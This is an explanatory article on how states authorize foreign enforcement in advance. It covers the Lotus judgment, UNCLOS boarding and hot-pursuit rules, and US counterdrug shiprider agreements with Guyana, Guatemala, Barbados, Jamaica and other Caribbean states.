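# Prearranged authorization of foreign enforcement in maritime and border law

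## Why a state needs permission to enforce its law abroad

Advance consent to foreign enforcement is permission one state gives another, before any incident, to board its ships, enter its waters or cross its land border and enforce the law there. States have given it for drug smuggling at sea, weapons shipments, fishing, police chases and a few kinds of disaster. Officials who wanted to stop a dangerous AI system in a foreign data centre would face the problem these agreements are meant to solve, because they might know exactly what to do but have no right to enter and do it.

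A state may write laws that cover conduct abroad, but it generally needs permission to enforce them there. France can make it a crime for a French citizen to take a bribe in Brazil, but French police can't fly to Brazil and arrest him. They lack enforcement jurisdiction there, which is a state's power to make people comply with its law by physical or official acts such as boarding, search, seizure and arrest. With few exceptions, that power belongs to the state where the person or thing is.

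### The Lotus judgment

The classic authority for this rule is the Lotus case. On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer Lotus hit a Turkish collier, the Boz-Kourt, on the high seas in the Aegean. The collier sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France protested that only French courts could try him for what he had done aboard a French ship. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice.

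Turkey won the Lotus case in September 1927 by the President's casting vote, after the judges had split evenly. The court held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a permissive rule allows it. The permissive rule can come from international custom or from a treaty.

The court held, however, that a state has wide discretion to apply its law in its own courts to events that happened elsewhere. Demons was in Constantinople when the Turkish authorities arrested him, so Turkey needed no special rule allowing it to prosecute him. The judges said that if a warship had happened to be at the scene of the collision, sending an officer aboard the foreign vessel to take evidence would "undoubtedly be contrary to international law". Turkish police did board the Lotus to hold an enquiry on the day it arrived, but they did so in a Turkish port.

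Wani (和仁, 2026), in *常設国際司法裁判所Lotus号事件判決の再検討（1）*, a re-examination of the Lotus judgment in Japanese, notes that the case is famous for the principle that international law permits whatever it does not prohibit. That principle applies only to what a state does within its own territory. For acts on foreign territory, the court's presumption is that a state may not act unless treaty or custom permits it. Judge Loder attacked the permissive principle in his dissent, but his complaint was that the majority had left states too free, so the dissent does not help a state that wants to act abroad.

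States later reversed the outcome for collisions on the high seas, where only the flag state or the accused person's own state may now prosecute, but they did not change the rule about enforcement in foreign territory. Barnes (2015), in *Flag States*, applies that rule to ships and concludes that a state may not enforce its law inside another state's territory or territorial sea, even on its own vessels, at least without the other state's consent.

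### Ships on the high seas

A coastal state is sovereign over its territorial sea, a belt of water up to 12 nautical miles wide (about 22 kilometres). A foreign coast guard generally needs the state's permission to make an arrest there, just as a foreign police force would on land.

Further out, where no state is sovereign, the United Nations (1982) Convention on the Law of the Sea, the main treaty on the subject, restricts who may police a ship by tying each ship to one state. This is the flag state, which has registered the ship and whose law and authority apply on board. Under Article 92, a ship on the high seas is subject to the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state, except in cases that the convention or another treaty expressly provides for. The Lotus judges had similarly treated a ship on the high seas as if it were part of its flag state's territory. In many of the agreements on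 drugs and weapons, the acting state (the one whose officers want to board or enter) is the United States, which had not joined the convention when the National Academies' *The International Legal Framework* appeared. The paper notes, though, that most of the convention's provisions are generally accepted as customary law, which binds the United States anyway.

Article 110 contains the main exceptions, known as the right of visit. A warship may board a foreign ship on the high seas if it has reasonable ground to suspect piracy, slave trading or, in some cases, unauthorized broadcasting. It may also board if it suspects that the ship has no nationality or is hiding that it shares the warship's nationality. An officer first checks the ship's papers, and the search may go further only if suspicion remains. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship must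 receive compensation for any loss.

The convention's list of grounds for boarding a foreign ship is short and rather dated. It includes pirate radio but not drug trafficking, illegal fishing or nuclear material. On drugs, Article 108 creates a general duty to cooperate and lets a flag state ask others for help with its own ships, but it gives a foreign navy no right to board uninvited. However, Article 110 makes an exception for acts of interference that "derive from powers conferred by treaty", and Article 92 contains a similar exception. These exceptions allow states to consent in advance by treaty, and most of the maritime agreements fall within them.

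Hot pursuit, in Article 111, is another exception to the flag state's exclusive authority, and the conditions are strict:

- The pursuing authorities need good reason to believe that the ship has broken the coastal state's law.
- The chase must begin while the ship, or one of its boats, is in waters where that law applies.
- The pursuer must first give a signal to stop that the other crew can see or hear.
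- The chase may continue onto the high seas only if nobody has interrupted it.
- Only warships, military aircraft and clearly marked government craft with authority for the task may carry it out.

In the Saiga case of 1999, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found that Guinea had applied its customs law too far from shore, and that the pursuit, arrest and prosecution that followed were therefore invalid (*Authorizations for maritime law enforcement operations*, 2017).

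Even if a chase has been lawful, the right of pursuit ends when the fleeing ship enters the territorial sea of its own state or a third state. A boat that cuts across a corner of a neighbour's waters and comes out the other side arguably ends the chase for good, because the pursuit is no longer continuous. *The Doctrine of Hot Pursuit in Tanzania* (Sharifu and Chando, 2021) opens with a remark by Captain Pottengal Mukundan, who directed the International Maritime Bureau, a body that tracks piracy. He said that pirates often work along territorial borders because "they know there is no right of pursuit across territorial waters".

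### Why asking each time can fail

The obvious remedy is to ask. The pursuing ship can stop at the line, radio its headquarters and request permission to go on.

Suppose a smuggler's boat enters a neighbour's territorial sea at 40 knots and heads straight for the shore, 12 nautical miles away. It will land in 18 minutes. In that time, the pursuing crew has to report its position, headquarters has to find an official in the neighbour's government who can authorize the pursuit, that official has to decide, perhaps after waking a minister, and the answer has to reach the ship. At night or on a public holiday, there may be nobody to ask. If the neighbour has no patrol boat nearby, permission that arrives after the smugglers land is of little more use than a refusal.

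The neighbour may fail to answer in time even when it is willing to help, and governments can work on that problem beforehand. One recommendation on hot pursuit, in the library of the Nippon Foundation, a Japanese philanthropic body, is that states review their existing agreements so that pursuit can continue into a partner's territorial sea, and agree on working procedures to ensure that permission is given.

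Pre-authorization by agreement is one of five legal bases for boarding described in *Authorizations for maritime law enforcement operations*. The others are the flag state's consent, the coastal state's own jurisdiction, the right of visit, and a UN Security Council resolution. A resolution can apply to states that would never agree, but the Council must vote on it, and any of the five permanent members can veto it.

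In the early days of the Proliferation Security Initiative, a US-led effort begun in 2003 to intercept weapons of mass destruction in transit, some American officials appeared to suggest that international law could allow boardings without consent when such weapons were at stake. That idea did not become the initiative's legal basis. Its principles require interceptions to be consistent with international law, and the National Academies committee concluded that the initiative had created no new legal authority.

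### Four designs

Governments have found four main ways to arrange the permission. They differ in who has to do something at the moment of crisis.

- Express authorization is a specific yes to a specific request. In June 2002 Cambodia answered a request from the French embassy with a diplomatic note that let France act against one named ship, the Winner.
- Deemed authorization is permission that a treaty or declaration treats as given when a request goes unanswered for a fixed time. Under the 2004 agreement between the United States and Liberia on weapons shipments, two hours of silence count as a yes.
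- Standing authorization covers every case that meets agreed conditions, and nobody has to ask. Under the 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement, inspectors from one member state may board another's fishing vessels on the high seas in areas that a regional fisheries body manages.
- A host officer can travel with the foreign force and give permission on the spot. US Coast Guard vessels carry such officers, known as shipriders, under agreements with Caribbean states.

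Express authorization leaves the most control with the flag state or the host state (the state on whose territory or in whose territorial sea the foreign officers act), because doing nothing amounts to a refusal. An agreement can speed up authorization by fixing the form of the request and naming a contact point to receive and answer requests. It can also set a deadline for answering, which is four hours in the US agreement with Croatia on weapons shipments. But a deadline alone doesn't turn silence into consent, so the agreement needs a further clause on what the boarding team may do if no answer arrives in time.

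Deemed authorization puts the burden on a government that objects, which has to notice the request and refuse it before the deadline. Standing authorization requires even less of the government at the time, because it made its decision when it signed the agreement. Any dispute is then about whether the case meets the conditions. Under a shiprider arrangement, an officer of the host state decides each case in person, without a telephone call, but the officer has to be aboard the right ship at the right time.

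The best form of authorization depends a good deal on the speed of the vessel being pursued. In two hours, a boat doing 40 knots covers 80 nautical miles, more than six times the width of a 12-mile territorial sea. A freighter doing 15 knots covers 30, and on the open ocean it will still be at sea. A two-hour deadline for answering a request therefore works well for cargo ships but is close to useless for speedboats. Stopping a speedboat requires either standing authorization or an officer already on the spot.

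All four designs change the rules only between the states that agreed to them, as the National Academies committee pointed out about the American counterdrug agreements. If the ship flies the flag of a state outside the agreement, or flees into the waters of one, the acting state must ask that state for permission.

### Boarding, detaining and prosecuting

Permission to enforce the law abroad consists of at least three separate permissions: to enter or board, to search and detain, and to prosecute. A state can grant one and withhold the others, and many disputes begin when somebody assumes that one includes the others.

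Barnes argues that a flag state that lets foreigners board and inspect its ship gives up part of an exclusive right, so lawyers should read the permission narrowly, and any power to arrest or detain needs its own express grant. On that reading, a team that has permission only to board and finds two tonnes of cocaine in the hold must ask the flag state again before arresting anyone. The captain's consent is weaker still. According to the US Navy's legal handbook, quoted in *Authorizations for maritime law enforcement operations*, it allows the visit but confers no law enforcement authority, and the captain can end the visit at any time.

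The Cambodian note about the Winner was broader. It authorized France to "intercept, inspect and take legal action", which covers every stage from the first approach to court proceedings, but this wording referred to the ship and did not mention the people on it.

A state can also have permission to prosecute without permission to board. Turkey could try Lieutenant Demons, although it could not lawfully have sent an officer aboard the Lotus on the high seas to fetch him. Because the two permissions are separate, a government nervous about foreign patrols can agree to let them board and still insist that any trial take place in its own courts.

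Article 105 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea allows any state both to seize a pirate ship on the high seas and arrest the people aboard, and to decide the penalties in its own courts. Off Somalia, this authority was not always enough to bring suspects to trial. Some of the states that sent navies had no complete piracy offence in their own law, or had one that applied only when the ship, a victim or a suspect was theirs. Their crews could lawfully board ships and detain suspects, but then had to release them or find another country willing to try them.

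## How US shiprider agreements work

The US agreements on drug smuggling at sea build on a procedure in the 1988 UN convention against drug trafficking, which lets a state ask for permission to board one suspect ship at a time (UNODC, 1988). The United States later persuaded dozens of governments to give some of these permissions in advance, so that a Coast Guard crew would not always have to ask during a chase.

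### Article 17 of the 1988 convention

The law of the sea requires states to cooperate against drug smuggling but sets out no procedure, so Article 17 provides one. A state with reasonable grounds to suspect a foreign ship of trafficking notifies the flag state and asks it to confirm the ship's registration. If the flag state confirms it, the first state requests authorization to act. The flag state can refuse, or it can authorize the other state to board and search the ship and, if it finds evidence, take action against the ship, the people and the cargo. The flag state can also attach conditions to its authorization.

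This arrangement requires the flag state's express authorization. Each state names an authority to receive and answer requests when it joins the convention. That authority must respond "expeditiously", but the convention does not set a deadline in hours. If the flag state does not reply, it has in effect refused the request.

The request procedure also applies only beyond the territorial sea. It covers ships "exercising freedom of navigation", which foreign ships can do only there, and a separate paragraph protects the rights of coastal states. *Drug Trafficking by Sea*, an article in *Marine Policy*, finds traces in the drafting history of a dispute over these outer waters. States disagreed about a coastal state's powers in the contiguous zone, the 12 nautical miles beyond its territorial sea, and about the legal nature of the exclusive economic zone, where a coastal state controls fishing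 and other resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore.

A remedy appears in paragraph 9 of Article 17, under which the parties "shall consider" making bilateral or regional agreements to carry out the article or make it more effective. This is a weak duty, but the United States has made such agreements, and the preambles of those with Guyana and Guatemala refer to this provision.

### The standard agreement

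The Coast Guard and the State Department have negotiated maritime enforcement agreements since the 1980s, according to *Bilateral Maritime Law Enforcement Agreements* (2025), a legal note from the US military's Indo-Pacific Command (USINDOPACOM). Negotiators adapt the Coast Guard's model text to each partner.

People often call the whole thing a shiprider agreement, but shipriders are only one part of it. IDGA's *Countering Narco-Terrorism*, an article on a defence trade site, counts four operational parts in the earliest standard agreements, among them shipriders, boarding and pursuit. The Indo-Pacific Command's lawyers now list seven usual provisions:

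- Boarding covers ships that fly the partner's flag, outside anyone's territorial sea.
- The shiprider provision puts one state's officers on the other's vessels.
- Pursuit lets a vessel follow a suspect into the partner's territorial sea.
- Entry to investigate lets it go in to check on a suspect that nobody was chasing.
- Overflight opens the partner's airspace to patrol aircraft.
- The order to land deals, in the drug agreements, with suspect planes.
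- Interdiction support helps officers move suspects, vessels and evidence through the partner's ports and territory.

The wording varies between partners in important ways. Barbados and Jamaica, for example, held out for their own terms. The wording also varies among partners that accepted most of the standard parts, such as Guyana and Guatemala. Guyana signed in 2001, and its text is in the Parliament of Guyana's *Agreement Between the Government of the Co-operative Republic of Guyana* and the United States. Guatemala signed in June 2003, and its text is in the U.S. government's *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* and Guatemala.

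Both agreements recognize the host state's authority. Under the agreement with Guyana, drug operations in Guyanese waters are "the responsibility of, and subject to the authority of" Guyana, and the United States may not conduct them without Guyana's permission. The agreement then grants that permission in advance for certain situations.

### Boarding the partner's ships

Guyana's agreement with the United States gives standing authorization to board ships that fly the Guyanese flag or claim Guyanese registration. Under Article 10, the agreement itself "constitutes the authorization" for US officers to board such a ship outside any state's territorial sea, and to search it and the people on it, if they have reasonable grounds to suspect it of trafficking. If the officers find drugs, they may detain the ship, its cargo and everyone on board until Guyana sends instructions.

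Under Article 7 of Guatemala's agreement, the United States must send a request for each ship it wants to board. The request must explain the suspicion and give the ship's position, along with its name, registration number and home port if known. Guatemala then has two hours to check whether the ship is Guatemalan. If it is, Guatemala can board the ship itself, let the United States do it, join the boarding or refuse. If Guatemala cannot tell in time, it can still authorize the boarding or deny that the ship is Guatemalan.

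If Guatemala does not respond within two hours of receiving the request, the United States "will be deemed to have been authorized" to board. The team may then inspect the ship's documents, question the people on board and search for drugs. Guatemala accepted this rule a year before Liberia accepted the same deadline for weapons shipments. The wording leaves it unclear whether a holding reply, such as "we are still checking", prevents this authorization, since it responds to the request without granting or refusing it. To make silence less likely, each government must keep contact points that can receive and answer requests "at any time".

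Boats without papers are subject to a quicker procedure, which is useful because smugglers' speedboats don't always carry any. If the crew claims that the boat is Guatemalan but it has no flag or markings, and the crew says it has no documents, the Americans may board at once to look for proof of nationality. If they find none, Guatemala will not object to their treating the boat as stateless, in which case they don't need a flag state's permission.

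The Guatemala agreement is also reciprocal. If a Guatemalan patrol asks about a ship that claims US nationality and the United States does not respond within two hours, the Guatemalans may board it. Article 10 of the Guyana agreement covers only American boardings of Guyanese ships.

### What the shiprider can do

A Guyanese shiprider is a uniformed member of the Guyana Defence Force's coast guard. Aboard a US vessel, the shiprider may allow the vessel to chase suspects into Guyanese waters or patrol there, may enforce Guyanese law, and may authorize the American officers to help. All of this is subject to Guyanese law, so the agreement can't give a shiprider a power that the officer doesn't have under Guyana's statutes.

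The Americans provide the ship and most of the people, but under Article 5 the Guyanese shiprider must personally carry out any search, seizure, detention or use of force that rests on the shiprider's authority. The US crew may help only if the shiprider expressly asks, and "only to the extent and in the manner requested", though they keep the right to defend themselves. One officer can't search a large fishing vessel and guard its crew at the same time, so shipriders presumably ask for help on almost every boarding. The rule still makes someone with Guyanese authority responsible for each step.

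Guatemala's agreement has nearly the same rule, and a US vessel must also fly the Guatemalan flag while it operates with Guatemala's authorization. The United States must put fluent Spanish speakers aboard as liaison officers whenever feasible.

Both agreements also cover ships of third states if the parties agree, so the US officers need not be on an American ship. This matters because Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the Netherlands and Spain lend ships to the US-led task force that tracks smugglers in the region, according to US House staff in *Western Hemisphere Drug Interdictions* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's record of a June 2019 hearing.

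An American shiprider on a Guyanese vessel has much less power. The officer can give advice and, where authorized, enforce US law outside Guyana's territorial sea, but can't authorize the vessel to enter US waters. Under the Guatemalan agreement, a US shiprider may authorize a Guatemalan patrol boat to do so. Both agreements let only American vessels enter the other country's waters without a shiprider.

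### Pursuit and entry without a shiprider

Article 6 lets a US vessel enter Guyanese waters without a Guyanese shiprider aboard if no Guyanese patrol vessel is close enough to investigate and the Americans notify Guyana. They can pursue a suspect vessel that they detected outside the territorial sea and that then fled into it. They can also enter to investigate a suspect vessel wherever they first saw it, so if a plane spotted a boat loading near the shore, a cutter (a large Coast Guard patrol ship) could go in after it.

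Notice requires no reply, unlike a request. It should come before the entry "unless not operationally feasible", in which case it should follow without delay. The Guyanese authorities might therefore first hear of an operation when American officers are already on the suspect boat. This is standing authorization, although Guyana can take over at any point by sending instructions.

The Guatemala agreement lets the Americans enter Guatemalan waters "if no objection is made", which gives Guatemala a veto. But the agreement does not specify how long a cutter should wait for an objection, although it sets a two-hour period for boardings on the high seas. It also allows a crew to enter without prior notice when giving notice is not possible, in which case Guatemala has no chance to object beforehand.

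Once inside, however, the Americans can do more in Guatemala than in Guyana. In Guatemala they may investigate, board and search, and may detain the vessel, cargo and people if they find evidence. In Guyana they may "monitor or board" the vessel and "secure the scene" while they wait. That clause doesn't include searching, although Article 10 of the same agreement expressly allows it on the high seas. Under Barnes's narrow reading of such permissions, a team that boards in Guyanese waters should ask before searching the hold.

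The USINDOPACOM lawyers, answering Chinese criticism of joint fisheries patrols in the Pacific, write that all activity under these agreements has the "explicit knowledge, consent, and participation of partner nation officials". This is accurate for shiprider operations but not for Article 6 of Guyana's agreement, under which an American ship may enter with no Guyanese officer aboard and sometimes before anyone in Guyana knows. Guyana consented in 2001 to a category of cases rather than to each entry.

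### Aircraft

Guyana must permit US aircraft on law enforcement operations to fly over its territory and waters. Guatemala must too, unless its authorities expressly object. The United States gives notice of its flights for planned operations. In unplanned ones, such as a chase, the two sides mainly exchange radio channels and other information to prevent a collision.

Under the agreements with Guyana and Guatemala, a US aircraft may relay an order from the partner country's authorities for a suspect plane to land in that country. Both agreements forbid either side to use force against civil aircraft in flight, so if the pilot ignores the order, the Americans can follow the plane and report where it goes but can't shoot it down. The USINDOPACOM note describes the relay provision as a power to direct vessels to port, but in both agreements it concerns aircraft.

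### One chase, three ways

A typical operation starts with intelligence about a shipment, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure record. A patrol plane finds the boat and reports it to the nearest ship, which launches a small boat or an armed helicopter to stop it.

Suppose a US cutter finds a speedboat 20 nautical miles off Guyana. The boat flies the Guyanese flag, has bales on its deck, and is heading for the coast at 40 knots. It will reach the territorial sea in 12 minutes and the beach 18 minutes later.

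With the agreement in force, the Americans can board on the high seas without calling anyone in Guyana, but they still need their own headquarters to approve the use of force. Captain Timothy Brown, the Coast Guard's chief of maritime law enforcement, and two colleagues describe a case involving such approval in an article for the Jewish Policy Center. The cutter Steadfast was chasing a speedboat 378 miles west of Acapulco, and the cutter's district command authorized warning shots and disabling fire. The crew of the pursuit boat then shot out the speedboat's engines. Someone on the speedboat set fire to a fuel barrel, and the boat burned and sank with much of its 900 kilograms of cocaine. The Coast Guard pulled six people from the water and took them to the United States for trial.

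In the Guyana chase, suppose the Americans are a little too slow and the speedboat crosses the line.

When a Guyanese shiprider is aboard a US cutter chasing a speedboat that carries cocaine, the cutter does not need to slow down. The shiprider authorizes the pursuit from the bridge, and from that point the team enforces Guyanese law. If the speedboat won't stop, the shiprider decides whether to use force. An American gunner may shoot at the engines only if the shiprider expressly asks and US rules also allow it. The shiprider seizes the boat and the cocaine and detains the crew. The suspects may well spend the night on the American cutter, but they are held there on Guyana's authority.

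When a US cutter has no shiprider aboard but the agreement includes a pursuit clause, the American commander must first find out whether a Guyanese patrol vessel is in the immediate vicinity. If one is, the clause doesn't apply and the Americans should leave the boat to the Guyanese vessel. If not, the Coast Guard notifies the Guyanese authorities and the cutter follows the boat into Guyanese waters.

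The US now decides whether to enter, within limits that Guyana set years before. Nobody on the cutter has authority to make an arrest under Guyanese law. The officers follow US law, international law and Coast Guard policy, and may use the minimum force reasonably necessary to board and secure the scene. They hold the boat, the drugs and the crew until Guyana decides what to do with them. Guyana might send its own officers to collect them.

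Suppose Guyana had joined the 1988 convention but had never signed an agreement with the United States. The Americans would have needed Guyana's authorization to board even on the high seas, and 12 minutes is not long to confirm a registration and get a decision. The cutter would have to stop at the edge of the territorial sea, because the right of hot pursuit ends there too.

The Coast Guard can still call Georgetown for permission to enter in this one case, or pass on the boat's position and hope that Guyana has a patrol nearby. If Guyana acts alone, its officers enforce its law, use any force and hold whatever they find. If Guyana has no patrol nearby and nobody answers the call, the Coast Guard can only track the boat on radar while the smugglers unload their cocaine.

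The agreements let American vessels into the partner's waters, but none of the three versions gives American officers standing permission to chase suspects inland, so a speedboat crew that reaches the beach can get away.

### After the arrest

Guyana has the "primary right to exercise jurisdiction" over a boat, cargo and crew that the United States stops in Guyanese waters, whether or not a shiprider was aboard. It has the same right over Guyanese ships stopped on the high seas. Guyana can prosecute, or it can waive that right and let the United States apply American law. Under the Guatemala agreement, an official may waive jurisdiction orally where Guatemalan law allows it, and the government must then confirm the waiver in writing through diplomatic channels. The written confirmation can matter if a defendant in a US court later disputes that the other state consented.

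Property follows slightly different rules. Under the Guyana agreement, Guyanese law governs what happens to assets that either side seizes in Guyanese waters. Outside the territorial sea, the seizing state's law applies, even if the boat is Guyanese. Either government may share the proceeds with the other.

These agreements offer little to a shipowner whose boat the United States damages without good reason. The two governments must consult about compensation if either asks, and the owner keeps any other legal rights. This is less definite than the compensation rule for the right of visit.

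A partner that comes to regret the arrangement can leave it. Guyana's withdrawal would take effect after a year, and Guatemala's after six months.

### How much the United States uses them

The number of agreements depends on which kinds are counted. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, once complained that 12 countries along the smuggling routes had no bilateral maritime agreement with the United States. By May 2019, the State Department had negotiated counterdrug agreements or operational procedures with 43 nations, according to staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Brown and his colleagues counted 34 agreements and procedures in the Western Hemisphere alone. USINDOPACOM's February 2025 figure of over 60 nations is higher because it includes agreements on migration, fishing and weapons.

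The best evidence that the agreements matter in daily work is also in the Jewish Policy Center article, which reports that nearly 60 percent of all Coast Guard interdictions in the 2020 fiscal year involved a bilateral agreement or operational procedures. The figure comes from the officers in charge of the work, who were well placed to know, but it covers a single year and appears in a magazine article, not in a regular official statistic. It also combines different kinds of help, which may range from letting a cutter enter foreign waters to telling the crew whom to call about a registration. Some flag states would have given permission without an agreement, so the figure doesn't show how many interdictions depended on one.

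No official source appears to publish the figures that would settle the matter: how many boardings took place under each agreement, how often a shiprider let a US vessel into territorial waters, and how often a two-hour deadline passed without a reply. Brown and his colleagues mention more than 1,100 drug cases over three years but don't say how many involved a chase into a partner's waters.

Seizure figures are much easier to find. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard sets historic record with amount of cocaine seized in FY25* (2025) reports nearly 510,000 pounds of cocaine, or about 231 tonnes, against an annual average of 167,000 pounds. But the House committee's staff had reported that the Coast Guard "removed" 223.8 tonnes in the 2017 fiscal year, or about 493,000 pounds, which is far above that average and almost as much as the later record. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable,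 because removals also include cocaine that smugglers sink or burn. Neither set shows how much of the cocaine the Coast Guard reached through an agreement.

Coast Guard removals rose between 2013 and 2018 but fell as a share of the estimated cocaine flow. The committee's staff estimated that non-commercial vessels carried 577 tonnes of cocaine in the 2013 fiscal year, of which the Coast Guard removed 88.4 tonnes, or about 15 percent. In 2018 it removed 209.6 of some 2,827 tonnes, or 7.4 percent. Better intelligence may explain part of the apparent growth in the flow. The leaders of the Coast Guard and of US Southern Command, which oversees military operations in the region, mainly blamed a shortage of ships and aircraft for the missed targets. An agreement can save a crew from waiting for permission, but it only helps if a crew is within reach.

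Since September 2025 the United States has also been attacking suspected drug boats with military force, in a separate campaign. Those strikes had killed more than five dozen people by the time gCaptain, a shipping news site, reported the Coast Guard's record. Under the Guyana and Guatemala agreements, by contrast, officers board suspect vessels and may use only the minimum force reasonably necessary.

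Suriname, Guyana's neighbour, has had a shiprider agreement with the United States for years, but it had fallen out of use by the time US Secretary of State Marco Rubio visited in March 2025. During the visit, Chandrikapersad Santokhi, then Suriname's president, said that the agreement would bring technical and material support against criminal organizations. Diálogo, a magazine published by US Southern Command, still described the reactivation as "pending" afterward, and it is unclear whether it has since taken effect. Even a working agreement would reach only part of the drug trade, because traffickers in Suriname move large quantities in shipping containers, which local officers can search in port without the help of a foreign ship.

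## How Caribbean states renegotiated the terms

Nine Caribbean governments signed shiprider agreements with the United States in the 18 months to September 1996. *U.S. Signs Ship Rider Agreements with 9 Caribbean Governments* (Zagaris, 1996) lists them as Trinidad and Tobago, the Dominican Republic, Belize, and six small island states in the eastern Caribbean (St Lucia, St Vincent, Grenada, Dominica, Antigua and Barbuda, and St Kitts and Nevis). Barbados, Colombia, Haiti, Honduras and Jamaica refused, but Barbados and Jamaica signed in 1997 after negotiating different terms.

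### The dispute over sovereignty

Jamaica's prime minister, P.J. Patterson, insisted that "no foreign security force would have a legal jurisdiction to exercise any powers" in Jamaica, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Pursuit of Traffickers Angers Caribbean Residents* (1997). The United States replied that a government gives its permission when it signs the treaty, so a US ship that later acts under it respects that government's sovereignty.

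The American reply is legally hard to fault. *Reflections on Jamaican sovereignty* (Jamaica Observer, 2015), a commentary on the dispute, accepts it and points out that states trade away part of some right in almost every treaty. Jamaica itself had let a court in London hear its final appeals since independence. The commentary concludes that Jamaica and Barbados were defending "political sovereignty", by which it means national pride.

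Pride was probably only part of the reason Caribbean governments objected to consenting in advance. A government that decides each case can refuse when the evidence is thin or when it no longer trusts the US administration. If it agrees beforehand to a whole category of cases, it loses that choice until it withdraws from the treaty.

Belize and Antigua and Barbuda told the Los Angeles Times that they felt compelled to sign by implied US threats to oppose their loans from international institutions. US officials denied applying undue pressure. The threat would have been credible, because US law at the time provided for votes against loans to countries that the president did not certify as cooperating on drugs. According to *US Intrusion Irks Jamaica*, a news report reposted by the Media Awareness Project, State Department official Patricia Hall threatened Jamaica with the loss of its certification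 when the talks dragged. The Los Angeles Times reported only that Hall had angered Patterson's government by saying that Jamaica was not arresting enough known traffickers.

Trinidad and Tobago gave a more practical reason for signing. It said it had neither the money nor the equipment to fight the traffickers alone. US aid to the Caribbean had fallen from $225 million in 1985 to $26 million a decade later, and Washington was also trying to end the region's special access to the European banana market. Caribbean leaders complained that US trade policy was pushing poor islanders towards the drug trade that the patrols were supposed to stop.

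Brown (1997), in *Now That the Ship Has Docked*, an article in the magazine of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), argued that the agreements could change international law for everyone in the region. When enough states act the same way for long enough, their practice can become customary law, which binds even states that never signed a treaty. A series of nearly identical treaties might therefore give the US a general right to police the Caribbean. Brown also objected that two governments cannot sign away the rights of a third whose ships or citizens are caught up in an operation.

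The first of Brown's fears looks less serious now. A practice becomes customary law only if states follow it as though the law already entitles or obliges them to. For three decades, the United States has kept signing treaties to obtain permission, acting as though it would have no right to proceed without them.

In Antigua, Hector (1997) complained in the newspaper Outlet about the "deafening silence" of people who knew the law, and credited Jamaica and Barbados with resisting. Their refusal led CARICOM to hold an emergency summit in December 1996, where leaders said they would try to merge the bilateral agreements into a regional one. Patterson was already negotiating with the Americans by then.

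### What Barbados and Jamaica changed

Antigua and Barbuda's agreement of April 1995, printed in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (2017), is an example of the early American text and took effect on the day it was signed. Brown counts Trinidad and Tobago among the states that signed the same text. Jamaica signed its agreement in May 1997, but it did not take effect until March 1998 because Jamaica first had to pass a statute. Barbados signed in June 1997, and its agreement did not take effect until October 1998. The US Department of State published it as *Shiprider Agreement Between the United States of America and Barbados* (1997).

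Antigua's agreement is one-sided. An Antiguan shiprider on a US ship can authorize it to enter Antiguan waters, but an American on an Antiguan ship can't authorize it to enter US waters. Barbados obtained the same powers for both sides. A Barbadian patrol boat may follow a suspect into the US territorial sea, including the waters around Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. In a 1998 report reprinted by The Gleaner (2025), Jamaica's security minister, K.D. Knight, said his country's agreement was to be "reciprocal in all areas". The Jamaican statute, *Maritime Drug Trafficking (Suppression)* (Ministry of Justice), accordingly lists sections on following ships into a treaty partner's waters and into Jamaica's.

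Brown admitted that neither country was likely to use most of these rights. Reciprocity probably matters more in the negotiation than in use, because the American side has to consider whether it would accept each clause in its own waters.

The treatment of a suspect boat inside the territorial sea shows the largest difference. Suppose a speedboat flees into the partner's waters and the US cutter behind it has no shiprider aboard:

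- Off Antigua, the Americans may follow, board and search the boat, and detain it if the evidence justifies that. They then wait for instructions.
- Off Barbados, they may follow the boat and order it to stop, but must report to the Barbadian authorities and ask what to do. They may give only the further help that Barbadian officials direct.
- Off Jamaica, they need permission both to pursue and to search. They normally get it by contacting the Central Authority, which is an officer of the Jamaica Defence Force acting for the state.

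Barbados accepted standing authorization for pursuit, despite its reputation for insisting on case-by-case permission, but it kept the decision about what happens once a US cutter catches up with the suspect boat. If a US ship finds a suspect boat already in Barbadian waters, it may enter only to keep the boat in sight, and only after checking that no Barbadian vessel is immediately available. Antigua's agreement lets a US ship in the same position board and search any suspect vessel that does not fly Antigua's flag, provided no Antiguan shiprider is available to embark. That clause affects ships of third states, which was one of Brown's complaints.

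On the high seas, Antigua gave standing authorization to board its ships. Barbados requires a request to check the ship's registration, but if Barbados doesn't respond within three hours of an oral request, it "will not object" to a boarding. This deemed authorization covers checking the papers, questioning the people on board and searching the ship, but does not mention detention. A separate article on custody refers to ships detained on the flag state's "express authority", which suggests that silence alone isn't enough to hold a Barbadian ship after the search.

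The rules on force are stricter too. Under the Barbados agreement, officers need prior authorization from the flag state or coastal state to fire their weapons, except for warning shots and self-defence. If the cutter Steadfast's chase had ended in Barbadian waters, its crew would have needed permission from Barbados, as well as from their own command, to shoot out the speedboat's engines. *Shiprider agreement should safeguard Jamaica's national self-respect* (Vasciannie, 2025) describes a similar rule in Jamaica's agreement. Officers there may carry only small arms and may fire them only when nothing less extreme will work. Getting authorization takes time, and a speedboat can reach the beach while someone looks for the official who can approve the shot.

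Barbados also limited what the United States could do with Barbadian citizens. If the United States detains a Barbadian ship on the high seas, Barbados has the right to prosecute. It may waive that right, but the waiver clause does not authorize either country to enforce its laws against the other's nationals. Jamaica later gave the United States more freedom to act.

The Guyana agreement of 2001 provides for little more than consultation between the two governments about damage. The Barbados agreement is more useful to a shipowner because it specifies who must handle the claim. The country whose officers carried out the boarding processes the claim under its own law and pays if it has merit. A Barbadian fisherman whose engine was wrecked in an American boarding would therefore begin by asking an American agency to judge the conduct of American officers. If the officers broke the agreement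 or acted unreasonably, the governments must consult about compensation when either asks, and Barbados may still pursue the claim through diplomatic channels.

Barbados can also leave on three months' notice, while Guyana must give a year's notice. Brown expected that the original American text might "unravel" once other governments saw Barbados's terms, but it survived. Four years later, Guyana accepted a version that granted narrower powers inside Guyanese waters than Antigua had conceded.

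### Jamaica's later changes

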